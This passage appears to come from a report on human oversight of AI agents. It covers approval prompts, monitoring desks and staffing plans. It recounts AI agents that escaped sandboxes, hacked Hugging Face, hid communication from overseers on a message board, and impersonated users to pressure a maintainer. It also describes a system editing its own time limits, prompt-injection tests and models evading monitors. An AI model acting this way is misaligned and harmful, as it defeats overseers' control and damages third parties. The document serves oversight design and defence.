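Telling the agents the stated limits worked much better than using a stronger model to check their actions. Codex and Qwen Code missed no fewer forbidden actions when a stronger model did the checking. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. When the agents received these limits and repeated all 128 tasks, none proposed a forbidden action.

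Yang and colleagues took the stated limits from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's won't always be. Still, the result shows where a human can contribute something that an automated check can't. The user often knows, for example, that a colleague's files are off limits, and a check can't take that into account unless somebody specifies it.

Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack the system. In one test, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people for approval doesn't keep them safe, but he wants more independent confirmation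 of Anthropic's claims and notes that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He doubts that any check could stop an agent from following a package's normal-looking setup instructions if they install a second, malicious package.

### Approving actions or plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. They could still be reviewing carefully, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which is more revealing than the approval rate alone.

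When users review a plan, they decide whether it describes the work they want, which they are best placed to judge. The plan is also written in ordinary language, and they see it before the agent has done anything. A permission prompt may instead show a line of code whose effects they have to work out in the middle of another task. The developers in Wu's survey likewise intervened mostly over the direction of the work. Of these developers, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task and 51% because it changed more than they had asked, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

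The 39% figure doesn't show how often users catch dangerous plans, however. Many users probably reject a plan because they would like a different design, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. The contrast shows that people engage with plans, which they must do to catch a dangerous one, but it doesn't prove that they would catch it.

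A good plan can also lead to a bad action. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe an AI system for automating research whose developers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit its own code to extend the limit, instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who had approved a plan to run those experiments would have had no warning of this.

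Plan approval therefore needs a way to hold the agent to the plan afterwards. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that an automated check could do much of this if the plan states what the agent may touch. But it is difficult to get people to state this. In Yan's experiment, another group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that the agent asked about.

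This group blocked 40% of the unwanted actions overall, compared with 60% for people who had set no rules. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the group later, without random assignment. It might work better if the agent drafted specific limits as part of its plan, such as "delete only files that you created this month", and the user corrected them.

### Does approving wear people down?

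In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, commands and explanations than a person can follow, so the person relies on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent writing. The person's skills also fade from disuse, as Bainbridge warned would happen to plant operators.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's approvals to evaluate and train AI systems. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful judgement even harder. An agent might also learn which problems its overseer is unlikely to inspect.

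The argument has stronger evidence for strain than for lost ability. In Wu's survey, half the developers said both that agents had reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding. But much of the paper's evidence for lost ability comes from people who used AI to write or think, and the paper doesn't include a study that followed approvers for months and measured their hit rate. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, which a company could test by checking whether its agent's plans become easier to approve without becoming better.

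Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy. Evidence from other sources bears on each of them, though only the second row comes from people who oversee AI agents:

| Remedy | Example | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation | Forcing people to wait before answering didn't stop them missing rare targets |
| Decision design | Review a batch of related changes together | Developers who inspect code changes line by line say they approve several risky actions more carefully |
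| Monitoring | Plant errors and track how long reviews take | Planted targets raised students' hit rates |
| Training | Do the work regularly without AI | Pilots struggled with navigation they never practised |
| Scheduling | Enforce breaks and rotate staff | Breaks reduced screeners' distress but didn't improve detection |
| Role design | Remove output targets and reward good oversight | A bonus for visible effort didn't make people more accurate |

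Planting errors has the best support, and it would also show an employer whether the other remedies work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers might reuse the results to judge staff. They also acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to keep them from relying too heavily on AI.

Their paper answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, but an agent acts, and the user has to keep track of its plan while it carries the plan out. They also argue that better explanations aren't enough, because reading them takes attention that approving actions has already used up.

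### Which decisions should people keep?

The opposing view is that machines should handle routine approvals, leaving people with decisions that are rare and hard to reverse. Anthropic takes roughly this position, though it still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since they would also reserve people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. In an earlier paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and Ghosh argued that the more control people give up, the greater the risks to them.

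The two sides disagree about whether people who no longer see the routine work will be ready for hard cases. Bainbridge's argument implies that they won't be. But approving prompts without reading them is also poor preparation for hard cases, so letting a machine handle those prompts may make people little less ready.

Filtering should also make dangerous actions more common among the cases that people see. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A person asked to approve every action sees one dangerous action per 1,000 prompts. If a check blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones, and sends every blocked action to a person, that person sees about 49 cases, roughly nine of them dangerous. The low-prevalence effect should then be much weaker. However, about one of the ten dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone seeing it, and more would if the user's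 wishes were unclear.

Yan's experiment included a small test of this arrangement. For a third group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to a person. People in this group blocked 54% of the unwanted actions, slightly fewer than the 60% blocked by people who saw everything. So filtering spared people eight prompts but didn't make them noticeably more careful. But unwanted actions were common in both groups, so we can't tell from this experiment what happens when filtering raises the share of dangerous actions people see from one in 1,000 to one in five.

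Dividing the work this way also requires the machine to recognise irreversible actions. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside a project, on the assumption that users can undo them, but in tests by Ji and colleagues, some of those files controlled which stored data existed. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how. They also want users to be able to reject an entire approach, because an agent that is refused one command may try another way to do the same thing. After one of their interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and found another way to continue.

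Restricting an agent's access is a safer way to prevent the worst outcomes than relying on someone's approval. Willison prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. An agent without the password to a company's live database can't delete it, even if a tired developer approves the command.

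## What would a good watch over advanced AI look like?

An AI developer that runs thousands of agents can't have a person approve each action. It relies on automated monitors to check what the agents do, and people get involved when a monitor flags something.

### Who does the watching?

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that run before any human responds. Detectors read the model's internal activity, an AI reviewer examines the model's actions, an AI agent investigates, and another automated investigation follows. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

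Reviewers read the cases that the monitors pass on. The AI website LLMBase reported that the reviewers for the system Tarre described in March came from OpenAI's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI's own testers were deliberately provoking the system. None reached the highest severity. The monitor had also flagged every case that employees reported through formal channels. This is a weak test because it leaves out any cases that both the employees and the monitor missed.

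OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Someone must also have the power to stop a run. According to OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident, the people OpenAI pages can end the experiment themselves. A central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* then halts the model's output within 35 seconds of the decision. The output also stops if that system goes down. OpenAI is working on ending evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page, and on clearer rules about who can isolate systems or approve a restart.

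If OpenAI meets all these targets, a dangerous run stops about an hour after the monitors notice it. An employer copying this arrangement would also need to know how many people share the rota, how often a page wakes each of them, and how many pages turn out to be real. According to OpenAI's report, new kinds of agent behaviour can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. Few people know all four fields, so whoever answers the page needs a quick way to reach specialists in the rest.

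### What staff noticed in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had already seen signs of trouble. On May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a shared service as a message board, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

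On July 5, after the shared service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline that day, and the tests resumed on July 7. The incident response leaders still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with each other.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks and changes the system. OpenAI's responders dealt with each alert as it came. Somebody also needed to connect the observations from May, June and July, but people who spend their shifts clearing a queue of alerts are unlikely to do this unless it is part of their job.

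The June decision resembles that of the airport officer who mistook a real rifle for a test. A model in a hacking test is supposed to probe computers, so the responders may have seen the alert as a sign that the test was working. Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in two weeks later, because the agents used a different flaw that time. But under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, staff would need a reason to let the test continue rather than a reason to stop it, as they did in June.

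Incident responders need permission to contact other companies and need to know whom to call. Hugging Face noticed the break-in of July 11 to 13 before OpenAI did, and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. OpenAI's alert came on July 19 and concerned activity inside its own systems. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

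The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in a cybersecurity test took harmful actions on the open internet from July 25 to July 28. Then a security alert flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The team running the test began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run within an hour.

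In both incidents, noticing the problem took much longer than the first response. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began, and AISI's came about three days after its agents started. Answering the page ten minutes sooner would have made little difference. AISI caught the problem through its general security monitoring and is now adding monitoring designed to watch a test while it runs. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but its engineers already knew what the agents had done when they made this assessment.

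OpenAI took longer to stop everything than AISI, which had only 122 runs to stop. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by July 23, then found another version still running on July 29. Authority to stop a model is of limited use to someone who doesn't know where it is running, which is a good reason to have a central system like Control Room.

Weekend cover also matters when planning rotas. OpenAI's alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came at weekends. The break-in ran from a Saturday to a Monday, and AISI's agents began on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since arranged for severe signals to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

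Hugging Face's responders also had trouble getting AI models to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried refused because the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The responders switched to an open-weight model, which they could run on their own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. An employer should choose and test such a model before an incident.

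### The student who held firm

In the most serious part of AISI's incident, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. Reuters (2026) found that an outsider had noticed the hidden code and posted a warning. He was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who was looking for software projects to help with to improve his résumé. The agent replied from two accounts, posing as different users, and argued in detail that he was wrong.

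Demir told Reuters that their arguments made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked again with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his accusation, and the project's creator eventually rejected the change.

A single catch is weak evidence that human review works, because nobody knows how many other people would have approved the code. Nobody had assigned Demir to check it. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

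The case is more useful as a guide to what a paid reviewer needs. Demir had already found the problem when the pressure began, so the danger was that he would change his mind. An employer can make this less likely by giving reviewers a colleague whose identity they can verify, and by telling them that agreement among unknown accounts isn't evidence. Reviewers also need a safe place to test a suspicion. AISI describes a member of the public who opened the suspect code in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

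### Which older lessons carry over?

Planting failures is easier at an AI company than in a control room because reviewers read records of what an agent did, and a fake record can't damage anything. OpenAI already tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and a company could test its reviewers on the same kind of material.

Drills work well for AI oversight too. An AI company can start a harmless dummy run whenever it likes and time how long its staff take to stop it, while a reactor operator can't practise an emergency shutdown on a working reactor on demand.

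The 20-minute limit for airport screeners is less relevant to reviewers, because they work through separate cases and can pause between them. They still need breaks, and the evidence on sleep and night work matters at least as much for them as for screeners.

Staffing calculations that work for an ordinary day don't work for a crisis, because copies of the same model can fail in the same way at the same time, much as Waymo's cars all requested help during the power cut. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to communicate. An oversight desk staffed only for its average workload would need help within minutes.

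The design of the work matters as well. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted a clear role and contact with other overseers. These preferences are sensible, though the workshops didn't measure how many errors people caught.

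AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. They also differ from reactors and X-ray machines in ways that could defeat even a well-run desk.

### Actions faster than a person can respond

The attack on Hugging Face left more than 17,000 recorded events, or about one every 15 seconds if they were spread evenly over three days. At that pace, a group of agents would take about 240 more actions in the hour that OpenAI's targets allow for an alert, a decision and a stop. On July 11, the agents shared stolen credentials among themselves 26 minutes after they first extracted internal data from Hugging Face. Responders who used their full 30 minutes to decide would have been too late to prevent that sharing.

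Bainbridge advised having the process stop itself when such failures occur. That suits AI research well, because pausing an experiment usually costs money and delays the work but harms nobody. A company could automatically pause any run that crosses a security boundary and let people decide whether to restart it. The same rule would be riskier for an AI system that a hospital depends on, because a sudden stop could hurt patients.

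People can still help with fast failures if there are early signs. The agents were active for weeks before the break-in, which gave staff plenty of time to act. For damage that takes seconds, the company has to limit what the system can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) as its protection during research. The July agents escaped theirs, so a company needs both a barrier and someone to respond when it fails.

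### Output that the overseer can't judge

A person would need 47 hours to read all 17,000 events at ten seconds each. Reading them one at a time might not help much anyway. As OpenAI pointed out in July, some models now work for hours, days or even weeks, and monitoring single actions no longer reveals what the model is trying to do.

Reviewers depend on AI to summarise what other AI systems did. If the summary leaves out the dangerous step, even a careful reviewer will approve the case. Demir asked Claude about an agent that, according to AISI, ran on another model from the same company. Claude confirmed his suspicions, but related models could share blind spots, much as two human checkers can miss the same hard cases. It would be safer to have a monitor from a different developer check some cases, and to let reviewers open the original record behind any summary.

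It is also easier for a reviewer to judge whether an action was allowed than whether it was clever or correct. Someone who can't follow an agent's code may still see that the agent used a password nobody gave it. In June, OpenAI's responders knew which test the suspicious activity came from, and they might have decided differently if they had asked whether that test permitted it. This approach requires written limits set in advance, and it doesn't help when an agent stays within them but produces subtly bad work. For that, the company needs experts in the subject, and for some output no expert may be good enough.

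### Failures nobody has seen before

An AI developer's list of known failures can go out of date with each new model, whereas reactor operators train for emergencies that engineers have studied for decades. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It acknowledges that making this documentation as rigorous as it is in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

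Planted failures are a limited defence here because they mostly help people find the kinds of failure the employer thought to plant. An employer should also have reviewers read randomly chosen sessions that no monitor flagged, since every alarm depends on someone having imagined the problem. Staff who notice something odd need a place to report it even if it fits no category. The message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May was neither an ordinary security breach nor an ordinary model error, which may partly explain why its importance was hard to recognise.

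### A system that may behave differently when watched

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. This makes overseeing it different from airport screening, where people also try to hide things but a suitcase's contents stay the same whether or not anyone is looking. AISI could not be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) considers models' awareness of evaluation together with whether test results hold outside the test.

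Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 sessions when it detects no sign of monitoring, and in one in 10,000 when it does. A company that estimates the risk from obviously monitored sessions will underestimate the risk in the others by a factor of ten. To reduce this error, the company can record every session in the same way and choose afterwards which ones people will read. Nothing in the session itself then indicates to the model whether a person will read the record.

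Planted failures test the overseer, not the model, so they don't solve this problem. They can also overstate the overseer's skill, since whoever writes them may be worse at hiding a failure than a capable model would be. Training can make the problem worse, because a model trained until the monitors stop raising alarms may have learned to avoid the monitors rather than to behave well. OpenAI therefore tries to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they are doing.

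### A staffing plan for a round-the-clock desk

The plan below is an example for an imaginary AI company. The company's monitors and testers send the desk six cases an hour, day and night, and each case takes a reviewer ten minutes on average.

| Part of the plan | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Posts at all times | Three reviewers and one shift lead |
| On call | One security engineer and one researcher who knows the current runs |
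| Desk staff | 16 reviewers and six shift leads |
| Shifts | Eight hours, plus 15 minutes to brief the next shift |
| Planted failures | One per reviewer per shift |
| Drills | One unannounced stop drill a week, at varying hours |
| Authority | Any reviewer can pause a run, but two people outside the project must approve a restart |
| Measures | Hit rate, false alarm rate and time from alert to stop, each by hour of day |

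The queueing formula used earlier for driverless cars implies that, with three reviewers at the desk, 9% of cases would have to wait and about 3% would wait more than five minutes. When one reviewer takes a break, those figures rise to 33% and 20%. Severe alerts should therefore skip the queue and go to the shift lead.

Staffing four posts for three shifts a day takes 4,380 shifts a year. If each person works 230 days and spends 23 of them on training and other work away from the desk, they can cover 207 shifts. The company then needs 16 reviewers and six shift leads. If six engineers and six researchers share the on-call duty, each is on call one week in six.

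The cases would keep each reviewer busy for only a third of the shift. Each could spend another hour reading four sessions that no monitor had flagged, or about 13,000 sessions a year across the desk. If one unflagged session in 10,000 contained a failure, the reviewers would find only one or two a year. This reading is therefore more useful for discovering new kinds of failure than for estimating how common failures are.

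Each reviewer would see 16 cases a shift, including one planted failure and one case that experts have confirmed to be harmless, to measure false alarms. At 207 planted failures a year, the company would have enough data after about ten months to compare individual reviewers with a reliability of 0.8, if the figures from airport screening applied. Until then, it should use the scores to decide what to teach and should not dismiss anyone because of them.

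The desk would plant failures nearly 3,300 times a year. If the company retires each failure after four uses, before reviewers can warn too many colleagues about it, someone has to write about 16 new ones a week, which is probably enough work for two people. These writers should not report to the head of the desk, who would benefit from easy tests. They should also keep scored tests apart from practice so that reviewers can make mistakes safely, which the Air Force's missile crews had nowhere to do.

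In a stop drill, the testers start a harmless run that behaves like a dangerous one and measure how long the desk takes to stop it. This tests the monitor, the paging system and the stop button as well as the people. If the desk passed 29 drills in a row, which would take nearly seven months at one a week, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the desk fails less than 10% of the time on drills of this kind. A few drills each year should send dozens of alerts at once to test how quickly the on-call staff can help.

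Reviewers need to know that nobody will punish them for a needless pause. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to prevent it. A reviewer who must persuade a project manager before stopping the project's run is close to that position. The company should count needless pauses and use them to improve the monitor, but not set a target for reducing them.

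A desk can only stop the dangerous runs that its monitor flags. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of dangerous runs, reviewers recognise 90% of those, and the desk stops 95% of the recognised ones in time. The company then stops 68% of dangerous runs. Reviewers who recognised every flagged dangerous run would raise this to only 76%, while a monitor that flagged 95% of dangerous runs would raise it to 81%. The company should therefore put some planted failures through the monitor instead of adding them directly to the reviewers' queue, so that it knows which part to improve.

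Many organisations can't afford 22 people for one desk. A smaller organisation could run its riskiest agents only while the desk is staffed. It would need four reviewers and two shift leads to cover the same four posts for one shift each weekday. It would have to pause those agents every night and weekend, so a test that needs 48 hours of computing would take six working days instead of two calendar days.
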